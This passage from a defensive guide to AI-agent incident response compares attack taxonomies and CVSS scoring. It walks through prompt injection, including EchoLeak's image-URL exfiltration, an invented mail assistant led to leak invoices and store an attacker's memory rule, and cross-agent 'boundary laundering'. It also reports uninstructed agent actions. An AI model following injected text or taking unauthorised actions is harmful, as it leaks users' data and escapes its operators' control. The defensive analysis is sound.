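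| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications, December 2025 | Weaknesses of agents, such as misused tools and poisoned memory | What more can go wrong when the model can act? |
| MITRE ATLAS, updated continually | Attackers' techniques, grouped by the stage of the attack | What did the attacker do at each step? |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Attacks, by the attacker's goal and access | What did the attacker want, and what did he need to control? |
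| CWE-1427 | One software weakness, the failure to neutralise input that goes into a model's prompt | What did the developers get wrong? |
| Microsoft's failure modes for agents, 2025 | Ways in which agents fail, with or without an attacker | How could this agent fail? |

One incident can have a correct label in every scheme. An analyst looking for similar attacks will want the ATLAS technique, while a developer fixing the product will find the CWE entry more useful.

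"Prompt injection" names only part of the cause of the invented incident. It describes the attacker's method, which the firm can't change, but omits a weakness the firm can fix, which is the assistant's permission to send mail while it reads messages from strangers. OWASP calls this weakness "excessive agency". A useful label gives both the method and the weakness that let it do harm.

These lists also omit many conventional threats to the systems around a model, such as stolen passwords. When Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assessed a medical assistant in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, they had to combine entries from ATLAS and OWASP with threats of this kind. A single attack can involve several threats. For example, an attacker might steal a clinician's password and then enter a prompt injection from the clinician's account.

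### One category per prompt

Overlapping labels make cases harder to count. In the sample of 100 advisories described earlier, 37 fitted more than one OWASP category, so the category totals add up to more than 100. Two analysts might also file the same case differently.

The jailbreak taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, is stricter and assigns every prompt to exactly one category at the lowest level (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*). The categories describe how a prompt manipulates the model, whatever harmful content it asks for. A request for bomb-making instructions wrapped in a scene from a novel therefore belongs in a different category from the same request written in a code.

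Classifying prompts by a shared rule makes results easier to compare. If two laboratories apply the same rule to the same prompts, they should get the same number of prompts in each category, so a difference in success rates reflects the models or the scoring. Testers can also sample evenly across the categories, which lets a developer see, for example, that a model resists role-play but fails on coded text. Without even sampling, Maple and colleagues warn, widely publicised jailbreaks dominate a test and less visible techniques get too little attention.

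The rule also discards information. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts use role-play, 60 use a code and 20 use both. If each prompt gets only one label, an analyst who counts coded prompts may find as few as 40. MLCommons includes composite prompts in its scope, but a prompt with a single label still can't count towards both techniques.

MLCommons can apply the rule because its taxonomy excludes conversations of several turns, attacks on training, weaknesses in infrastructure and indirect prompt injection. The attack on the mail assistant is therefore outside the taxonomy, and it would be hard to fit into any scheme of this kind because it combined hidden text, excessive permissions and a memory that accepted new rules. The MLCommons rule seems right for a benchmark, but several labels are more useful than one for an incident.

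### Instructed and uninstructed actions

None of these labels shows whether the AI system was attacked or went wrong on its own. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA makes this distinction central. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures used to define the scope of the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

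An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. By this definition, the theft of the invoices was instructed, as is any action that results from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model.

The agencies relate control incidents to NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, while in a control incident, the source is an AI system. Control incidents need not involve computer security. The guidance gives the examples of an agent moving physical machinery or making payments without authorisation.

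Separating failures that an attacker directed from those that nobody directed helps investigators find the cause. If an attacker directed the action, investigators should look for the hostile text and the permissions that let it do harm. If nobody did, removing hostile text won't help, and the cause may lie in the model's training, the wording of the task or a gap in the agent's confinement. A developer who counted both kinds together could also mistake a drop in attacks for an improvement in the agent's obedience.

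The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar objects that the definition leaves out the organisations most likely to need help. He reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. None of the victims was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. Companies that use agents also have to deal with prompt injection. He argues that any such event is an intrusion from the victim's point of view.

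He sells security services to such companies, but his point about victims is sound. A firm that has lost its invoices needs to warn its customers, no matter who directed the assistant. The guidance partly allows for this. It recognises that an agent in a control incident can also cause a cybersecurity incident at another organisation, so the same break-in can be a control incident for the developer and a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

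The distinction is also hard to apply early, because investigators need to know what was in the agent's context to decide whether an attacker directed an action, and they may not recover that for days. They should therefore begin containment before they have settled on a label. Some runs will also include both instructed and uninstructed actions, so investigators should label each action rather than the whole run. For example, if the supplier's message had asked only for the invoices and the assistant had then deleted the message unprompted, the theft would count as instructed but the deletion might not.

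### NIST's plan to separate attacks from malfunctions

NIST may build a similar division into SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST confirmed in November 2026 that it plans to update the guide but did not commit to that structure.

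The idea goes back to the May workshop, where Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In "AI under attack", someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or of systems connected to it. In "misuse or malfunction", the AI system's use or failure causes harm. This category includes criminals who use a model to plan an attack, agents that exploit flaws in how their developers score them, and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

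Jailbreaks are harder to classify than prompt injections. Raunak and Cihon list help with making a bioweapon as misuse. McGregor argues in his slides that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails, and he counts it as a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it isn't supposed to answer. Jailbreaking a model to get bomb-making instructions could therefore fall under Part A for defeating a safeguard and under Part B for the harm.

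Attackers can also use AI in an ordinary attack without targeting an AI system. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes a model that writes more convincing phishing messages and one that runs an attacker's whole campaign. He places the first outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident and asks what guidance would suit cases where only the attacker uses AI. The victim might respond to a phishing message the same way whether or not AI wrote it, so an "AI" label would add little.

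Two parts would still be an improvement, because a team that looks only for intruders may miss an agent that does damage without any intruder involved. But NIST will need a rule for incidents that belong in both, and a small firm can't be expected to choose the correct part before it knows what happened.

### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate a software vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.0 and above are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with how much damage a successful attack does. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the formula for the first part:

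E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each factor has a few permitted values. These are the weights when an attack stays within one security domain:

| Factor | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): how close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC): whether success needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
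| Privileges required (PR): what access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI): whether a legitimate user must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The damage depends on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each rated none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56):

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The base score is the sum of E and the impact, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10.

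Suppose the firm in the invented incident scores only the theft of invoices, with a high impact on confidentiality. Anyone can send it an email, so the attack works over a network and needs no privileges. The other two factors are open to argument because the attack required the clerk to ask for a summary, which was a normal part of the morning's work, and because it usually failed.

| | No user interaction | User interaction required |
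|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| High complexity | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The same theft is therefore high or medium severity depending on two choices that reasonable people could make differently.

Complexity is the harder choice for a non-deterministic system. In version 3.1, low complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high complexity means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as timing. An attack that works in 10% of runs isn't repeatable in the ordinary sense, but fifty independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. A high rating multiplies E by 0.57 whatever the success rate, so an attack that works one time in ten would get the same score as one that works one time in a million.

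CVSS also rates the vulnerability regardless of what an attacker did with it, so the score would be the same if the attacker had stolen nothing. For control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set severity criteria in advance and suggest that severity could depend on the actions taken and the impact on internal and external systems. They leave a standard incident score for future work. Until there is one, the firm will have to write its own scale, which should give weight to whether it can reverse the damage.

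### One attack path through a medical system

A single score also doesn't show the steps that lead up to an attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi try to capture these by scoring the whole sequence. Their example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and uses outside tools such as translators. They draw a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Each tree has the goal at the top and the steps towards it below, with possible defences attached to the steps.

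The trees use three rules to combine the scores:

- If any one of several steps is enough, the attacker picks the easiest, so the highest E counts.
- If the attacker needs all of them, the hardest limits him, so the lowest E counts.
- If one step has to follow another, the lower of the two counts as well.

One path to the first goal is to take control of what reaches the model and then inject a prompt that changes its medical advice. The researchers found a published vulnerability resembling each step and borrowed its CVSS values. There are five ways to take control:

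| Way in | E | E after controls | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | 0.71 | Stronger login, short-lived sessions |
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 | Malware detection, sessions tied to one device |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 1.23 | Fewer permissions for each role |
| Steal a session or API key | 2.07 | 0.90 | Keys with narrower permissions |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | 1.62 | Stricter checks on the encrypted connection |

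The attacker needs only one of these, so the first stage scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89. The path takes the lower of the two scores, so it is 3.89 as well. The impact score is 3.60, because the impact is high on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. Adding the path and impact scores gives 7.49, which rounds up to a base score of 7.5.

Protecting only the users' computers would achieve little, because an attacker could still hijack an account or act as a malicious user, each with a score of 2.84. Applying all the controls in the table reduces the path score to 1.62, which would give a base score of 5.3. Guardrails on the injection step alone, such as marking outside text as data, reduce the path score to 2.22, for a base score of 5.9. If the hospital already has all the controls in the table, adding guardrails and human approval for important actions doesn't reduce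 the path score further. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see approval as a useful last resort for high-impact clinical actions, though they give it the highest of their four cost levels.

This method helps compare defences, but the result depends on which entry routes the tree includes. The five above all involve a compromised user, computer, key or connection. The mail assistant's attacker needed none of these, because a mailbox accepts messages from strangers. If the firm adds "send an email" as a sixth route, the first stage stays at 3.89 however well the firm protects its accounts, so only controls on the second stage can lower the score.

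The method also has an odd rule for rating the complexity of the injection step. It uses the complexity shared by most of the ways in and counts a tie as high. Four of the five ways in have low complexity. If the attacker discovered three more, all with high complexity, the resulting tie would lower the injection step's score from 3.89 to 2.22 and lower the path's score too. The system would look safer even though the attacker had more options and could still use every easy one. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but it lowers the estimated risk.

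The effects of the defences are also assumptions. A guardrail that changes the complexity from low to high reduces E by the same amount whether it blocks nearly every injection or only a few. The score also leaves out logging and alerts, which can limit the damage without making attacks harder. Many of the original paths score near 7.5, so the researchers recommend using the scores to compare a path before and after a defence, and warn against treating equal scores as equal risks.

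### Proposed extensions to CVSS

Nagaraja and Bahsi see version 4.0 of CVSS as a natural next step. It separates the attacker's effort from conditions that must already exist in the target, and it divides user interaction into passive and active. The clerk's request for a summary would fit "passive" quite well. Version 3.1 cannot directly represent an agent stuck in a loop or an attack that runs up the victim's bill. Nagaraja and Bahsi also expect version 4.0 to suit shared services better.

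OWASP's draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System adds ratings for an agent's characteristics, such as its autonomy, tools, persistent memory and non-determinism, to the CVSS score. This makes sense for ranking agents, since the same injection can do more harm through an agent that can send mail. But a non-determinism rating can't replace a measured attack success rate, because two equally unpredictable agents might fail in 10% and 0.01% of attacks.

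The simplest solution is to report the success rate separately from the CVSS score. The firm can publish the score with the choices behind it, then add the success rate per attempt, the number of runs and the number of attempts it expects an attacker to make. A reader who disagrees about the attack complexity can then recalculate the score and still use the measured success rate.

### EchoLeak in each scheme

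EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the schemes apply to a real vulnerability. Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found and named the flaw, and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its identifier in a public list of vulnerabilities.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot's search step can retrieve the email and add it to the context along with confidential material. The instructions make the model put some of that material into the web address of an image. The employee's software then automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address and the data in it out of the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been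 affected.

Apart from Microsoft's CVSS score, the labels below are a reading of each scheme's definitions, not official assignments.

| Scheme | Label for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| OWASP, language model applications | Prompt injection, leading to disclosure of sensitive information |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then data leakage |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy, by an attacker who controls content the model reads |
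| CWE | CWE-1427 |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's term for the indirect kind |
| MLCommons jailbreak taxonomy | None, because indirect injection is out of scope |
| Raunak and Cihon's two categories | AI under attack, if someone exploits it |
| Control incident, October 2026 guidance | No, because the attacker directs the action |
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.3, critical |

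The schemes agree fairly well on the attack method, but most of the labels omit automatic image loading, which an ordinary software change can prevent. An engineer who had only the labels might work on the model's resistance to hostile text and leave image loading on, so data could still get out.

Microsoft's score also depends on judgment. Microsoft assumed low complexity and no user interaction, although the employee has to ask Copilot something. It also assumed that the attack crosses from one security domain into another and slightly harms integrity. Without those last two assumptions, the formula gives 7.5, which matches the score for the medical path and the highest of the four scores for the stolen invoices.

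The firm in the invented incident can put its own findings in one line:

**Indirect prompt injection by email, enabled by excessive permissions; completed attack on an AI system; invoices disclosed irreversibly and memory altered; CVSS 3.1 score for the invoice theft 5.3 to 7.5; 2 successes in 20 replays.**

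## Containing a misled system

Containment limits what a misled system can reach or do. The mail assistant took all four harmful actions in a single run, too quickly for anyone to step in. Only limits the firm had set in advance could have stopped the first invoice. Cutting off access during the incident can still reduce later harm, for example by closing the invoice folder before a stranger opens it.

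### Privilege limits

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An assistant summarising unread mail needs permission only to read the unread messages. The firm gave its assistant every permission that any of the clerk's requests might need, and left them all active in every run.

Permissions can also expire. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives an agent a separate signed token for each tool at the start of a session. By default, a token stops working after 600 seconds or 50 uses.

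A login alone can't enforce least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is authorised to do there. The mail server accepted the invoices because the assistant had a valid login. To refuse them, some software would also have needed the information that the clerk had asked only for a summary.

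David C cites a stricter rule, which reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. He traces it to an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger's message stays in the context after the model has read it, so the software can restore the privileges only by starting a fresh context without that message or anything the model generated from it.

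### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to live with. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta suggests three ways for a mail assistant to comply. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

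Restricting what the assistant sends suits the invented firm best, because the clerk wants summaries of mail from strangers. Under a strict reading of C, the software would have blocked all four of the assistant's actions, including saving the rule, because that changes the state of its memory. The assistant could still have opened the invoices, though David C's rule would have prevented it from doing so.

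That difference matters if the developer overlooks a way for data to leave. In EchoLeak, the data left through an automatically loaded image, which a developer might not have counted as communication. An agent that seems to have only A and B may therefore have all three.

An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with access to the open internet but not to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it enters internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can't send out what it reads there.

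Meta warns that a user may approve actions without checking them and that the rule doesn't prevent false information in an answer. The rule helps a firm spot a dangerous design quickly, but the firm still needs software to enforce the limits.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies limits to individual pieces of data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

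1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see the mail, web pages or other untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never reads it.
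4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Each policy is a small Python function.

For the clerk's request, the plan would fetch the unread mail, have the quarantined model summarise it and display the result. The plan contains no call that sends mail or creates a link. The hidden text can't add one, but it can still make the summary false.

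The labels matter when an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. This is a slightly simplified version of a plan that Nikolaou and colleagues give:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: {messages}")
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Suppose a stranger posts in the channel that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model may return the stranger's address, and the interpreter will send the message there, as planned. A policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient taken from untrusted text. But it will also refuse Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, since both addresses carry the same label.

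### CaMeL's results and cost

Test results depend heavily on whether these policies are on. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues left them off in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), so only the separation between plan and data protected the agents. They extended the AgentDojo benchmark to systems in which one agent calls others, and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with a new version designed for several agents. The new version made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

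Turning the policies on can reduce utility far more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that policy checks stopped every attack but caused a "utility collapse". One reason may be that, as in the example with Bob's address, a policy that checks only where a value came from can't distinguish a correct value from a false one.

Injections succeeded when the policies were off. In two trials, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool. Although this plan was fixed, it allowed almost anything, because whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to use.

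CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded two successful injections, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. One was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it covers. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text-matching check wrongly counted this as a successful attack.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which used the same model for both roles. Because CaMeL checks its policies just before each tool call, a long plan can fail at its last step, after the firm has paid for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check some rules before any tool runs, and ask the privileged model to repair a plan that breaks one. Their check considers more paths through a loop than can occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

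A small firm could reasonably start with policies for the few actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as sending attachments outside the firm.

Agents that call other agents need more care. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent treated the summary as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the hidden text and added the email to its plan.

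The researchers call this "boundary laundering". Their new version prevents it by passing instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached. The benchmark's attacks rarely got past separate copies of CaMeL, but an attacker who knows how a firm's agents are connected can target this gap.

### What each design pattern gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. All six are meant to prevent untrusted input from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it, and each gives up some of the agent's flexibility to do so.

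| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee, and any use of the results | Nothing through the results, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | New steps in response to what it finds | Change the contents of a planned email |
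| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that it can't split up this way | Get a hostile document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model has tools but handles untrusted text only by reference, while another reads the text without tools | Plans that depend on what the text says | Alter the text that the second model produces |
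| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads untrusted data | Tasks that it can't program in advance | Alter the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that might have improved the answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

How much usefulness an agent loses to containment depends on its task. An agent that answers questions from a database loses a lot if it can't see the result of one query before writing the next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, since a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

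Suppose, though, that the clerk asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question from recent mail. The plan has to include a reply, and hidden text in the question could make the assistant encode confidential information in that reply using invisible characters. The clerk could read the draft carefully, approve it and still leak the data. So the firm should also restrict which messages the assistant can search when it writes to an outsider.

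### Cutting off a system during an incident

If the preset limits fail, the firm has to cut the system off. The order below suits an agent that may still be running.

1. **Suspend the run.** The surrounding software should stop making tool calls and hold any queued or scheduled runs. Typing "stop" into the chat is not enough, because it only adds text to the context of a model that may be following someone else's instructions. Suspending the process is better than killing it, which can destroy anything not yet in the log.
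2. **Revoke credentials and sessions.** Changing a password may leave existing sessions open. An agent often holds an access token, which some services accept until it expires, and a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens. The firm should revoke both and test that the old ones fail. It should also replace any password or key the agent could have read, since the attacker may have a copy.
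3. **Disable tools.** The firm should do this in the software that carries out tool calls, because the model may ignore an instruction not to use them. Otherwise the agent gets its full powers back as soon as someone issues a new login. Tools that send data out, delete it or write to memory should go first.
4. **Block the source content.** The hostile text may also be in other mailboxes, search indexes or shared folders, where another run could read it. The firm should remove it from all of them and keep a copy. Blocking the sender or the exact wording stops only this version, and an attacker can easily reword it.
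5. **Preserve evidence.** The firm should copy the logs, the memory and the hostile message to an account the agent can't reach.

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. That is sensible if no harm is ongoing, but a firm whose invoices are exposed through a public link can't wait for a complete copy of every log. It can contain the system with steps that destroy little evidence, such as suspending a run or disabling an account, and make the full copies afterwards.

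Some cut-offs destroy evidence. Resetting the assistant's memory would delete the attacker's rule, and closing a link may delete the record of who opened it. The firm should take a minute to export that record first.

Containment is easier when the agent has its own account. If it acts through the clerk's login, revoking its access also locks out the clerk.

### Why isolating one machine is insufficient

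The usual response to an infected computer is to disconnect it from the network. In the invented incident, disconnecting the clerk's computer would have left almost everything running.

| Place | What could continue |
|---|---|
| The assistant's server | Scheduled runs, if the assistant runs outside the clerk's computer |
| Mail service | Messages sent with the assistant's token |
| File service | Access to the invoice folder for anyone who has the link |
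| Memory | Later runs that load the rule to trust the attacker |
| Other agents | Actions based on text that the assistant passed to them |

Revoking the assistant's token wouldn't close the link either, because the link works without a login. The firm therefore has to check each service for anything the assistant created, such as links, forwarding rules, scheduled jobs and new keys.

It needs a list of these services before an incident. For each one, the list should record which credentials the agent uses, who can revoke them and how long revocation takes. If a vendor runs the assistant, the list should also include an emergency contact who can suspend it.

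### Restricting an agent in stages

A firm can also reduce an agent's powers in stages. SafeHarness, the defence with expiring tokens, sorts tools into five risk tiers and disables the riskiest first.

| Level | Tools the agent can still use |
|---|---|
| 0 | All tools |
| 1 | All except destructive ones |
| 2 | Tools that read, write or execute commands, but none that use the network |
| 3 | Tools that read or write |
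| 4 | Read-only tools |

SafeHarness checks each proposed tool call with fixed rules and sends doubtful cases to a separate language model. If that model classifies a call as unsafe, SafeHarness blocks it and raises the restriction on the agent's tools by one level. If the model attributes the call to an injection, SafeHarness also returns the environment to an earlier saved state. Every five consecutive safe actions lower the restriction by one level, so an agent at level 4 needs 20 safe actions to recover all its tools.

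This order would not suit the mail assistant. Sending an email is a network action, so after one detection the assistant could still send invoices. It could also write a rule to memory at every level below 4. The firm should first disable the tools that could do it the most harm, which in this case are those for sending mail and creating links.

Automatic recovery is also risky, because an attacker could write instructions that tell the agent to take five harmless actions and then try again. Lin and colleagues describe attackers who adapt to SafeHarness as an open problem. It would be safer to restore dangerous permissions only after a person has checked the run or the software has started a fresh context.

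The researchers tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, without an attack and under five kinds of attack. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode. The last column includes the runs without an attack.

| Agent design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed safely | All tasks with a meaningful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that alternates reasoning and actions | 49.2% → 26.4% | 45.6% → 67.5% | 95.3% → 94.3% |
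| An agent with a critic that reviews its actions | 39.4% → 20.2% | 48.1% → 59.4% | 86.5% → 77.9% |
| An agent that saves and reuses skills | 60.9% → 38.0% | 33.9% → 56.5% | 95.3% → 95.1% |

SafeHarness helped, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded against each design. Adding only a safety policy to the prompt reduced the first design's attack success rate from 49.2% to 38.7%, nearly half of SafeHarness's improvement. For the agent with a critic, the policy alone led to a higher safe completion rate than SafeHarness, 62.3% compared with 59.4%.

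The figures measure all of SafeHarness's defences together, including its filters, so they don't show how much the restriction levels contributed. The tools were also simulated. GPT-4o-mini both checked actions inside SafeHarness and scored the finished runs, so an attack that got past the check might also have been scored incorrectly. Nguyen and colleagues had already found the same model to be an unreliable judge.

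### Full shutdown or reduced service

Restrictions also affect normal work. In 200 tasks without an attack, the share that got a meaningful response from the agent with a critic fell from 81.5% to 69.5%. SafeHarness blocked 118 actions in those tasks. Some of these blocks were correct, because many tasks in the benchmark ask for something an agent should refuse, such as deleting a system folder.

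The firm can estimate when a restriction is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that an alert is real, and H the further harm that a real attack would do before someone checks the alert. Reduced service costs d and prevents a share f of that harm. It is worth using if

q × f × H > d

A full shutdown costs D and, in this simple model, prevents all further harm. It is better than reduced service if

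q × (1 − f) × H > D − d

Suppose H is £20,000, d is £100, D is £400 and f is 95%. All figures in this example are invented. Reduced service is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. A full shutdown is justified only if that chance is more than 30%.

Most alerts may fall between those two values. If the assistant makes 4,000 runs a month and one is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of normal runs will average about 40 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a month, so only about 2% of alerts are real. The software should therefore restrict the assistant immediately and let a person decide whether to shut it down.

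An agent can do its damage in seconds, so restricting it before a person reviews the warning limits the harm, and reviewing quickly afterwards limits the disruption from false alarms. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to perfect an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one before it does any damage. In the firm's replays, three runs failed to send invoices because the attachments were too large, and each failure should have triggered an alert.

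An attacker may also want to cause a false alarm. If any suspicious message shuts down the assistant, a single email can stop the clerk from using it. Restricting only the run that read the message limits the disruption, as long as that run hasn't written to shared memory or passed text to another agent.

Full shutdown is better when the firm doesn't know which credentials or agents the attack has reached, or when the agent can still do something irreversible and nobody can disable the relevant tool separately. The firm then needs another way to do the work. The clerk can read the mail in place of the mail assistant, but a hospital would need to prepare and practise its alternative.

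### The CoSAI playbook for prompt injection

CoSAI includes a sample playbook for prompt injection. It begins by scanning user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known hostile patterns. If it finds an injection, the response depends on how the text got in:

| Source of the injection | Response |
|---|---|
| User input | Suspend the session and ask a person to review the prompt history |
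| Retrieved content | Validate it more strictly, rank it lower or remove it |
| Agent configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

In all three cases, the playbook then alerts the security team, sends it a trace of the run and logs the incident. The playbook follows the structure of CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks that software can run, so a firm could automate the first response.

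The playbook is a useful outline, but it would not have contained the invented incident. The supplier's message counts as retrieved content, so responders would filter or remove it. No branch of the playbook revokes credentials, so the assistant would keep its login. It would also keep its tools, and the public link would stay open.

The playbook's detection step is also weak. It searches for known patterns, so it misses rewordings, and the playbook ends if the search finds nothing. A firm needs a second way to start the response, such as an alert when an agent creates a public link.

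The rest of CoSAI's framework fills some of these gaps. It recommends disabling tools and tightening authorisation for agents, and isolating sessions and resetting the memory for systems with memory. Its overview also mentions revoking leaked keys. The framework makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while engineers do it. A small firm may have one person in both roles, but it should decide in advance who can switch the assistant off without asking anyone.

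### The first 90 minutes of the invented incident

The firm uses the playbook to classify the attack and notify people, and adds the missing cut-offs. All the details below are invented.

| Time | Event or action |
|---|---|
| 9:14 | The assistant sends the invoices, creates the link, bins the message and saves the rule. |
| 9:21 | The file service alerts the firm's administrator to a new public link. |
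| 9:23 | She suspends the assistant and holds its scheduled runs. |
| 9:25 | She exports the link's settings and access record, then closes the link. |
| 9:29 | She revokes the assistant's tokens for mail and files, ends its sessions and confirms that the old tokens fail. |
| 9:34 | She disables the tools for sending mail, sharing files, binning messages and saving to memory. |
| 9:40 | She copies the supplier's message from the bin, removes it from the mailbox, and blocks the sender and the address that received the invoices. |
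| 9:50 | She copies the logs and the memory to a separate account and stops new runs from loading the memory. |
| 10:05 | She alerts the firm's owner, sends him the trace and opens an incident record. |
| 10:20 | She looks for other runs since 9:14, and for agents that received text from the assistant. |
| 10:45 | She restarts the assistant with new credentials that only let it read mail, and with an empty memory. |

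She closes the link before revoking the tokens because anyone with the link can download invoices, while the suspended assistant can't act. The link was open for 11 minutes. Software that automatically closed any new public link and suspended the assistant would have reduced that to seconds and prevented the last two actions, but the invoices had already left the firm by email, which only a limit on sending mail could have prevented.

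The restarted assistant can summarise mail but can't reply to it, share files or remember anything. A hostile message could still make a summary false, so the administrator tells the clerk to check any change to bank details by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already has.

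## Undoing the actions already taken

By 10:45 the assistant in the invented incident could no longer send mail or share files, but three invoices were already in a stranger's mailbox. Containment doesn't undo earlier actions, so the firm now has to find out which of them it can reverse and what to do about the rest.

Researchers have written little about this step. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts 452 safeguards in the literature, of which only two concern recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that 27 of the 435 works it surveys include a rollback mechanism, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. Companies do need to reverse agents' actions, and *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of respondents had done so.

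### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a new action can offset it and leave only a difference the firm can accept, and irreversible if neither is possible. A mistaken charge, for example, is compensable because a refund returns the money, though not the time the customer spent complaining.

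Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The software has a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy it made before the action.
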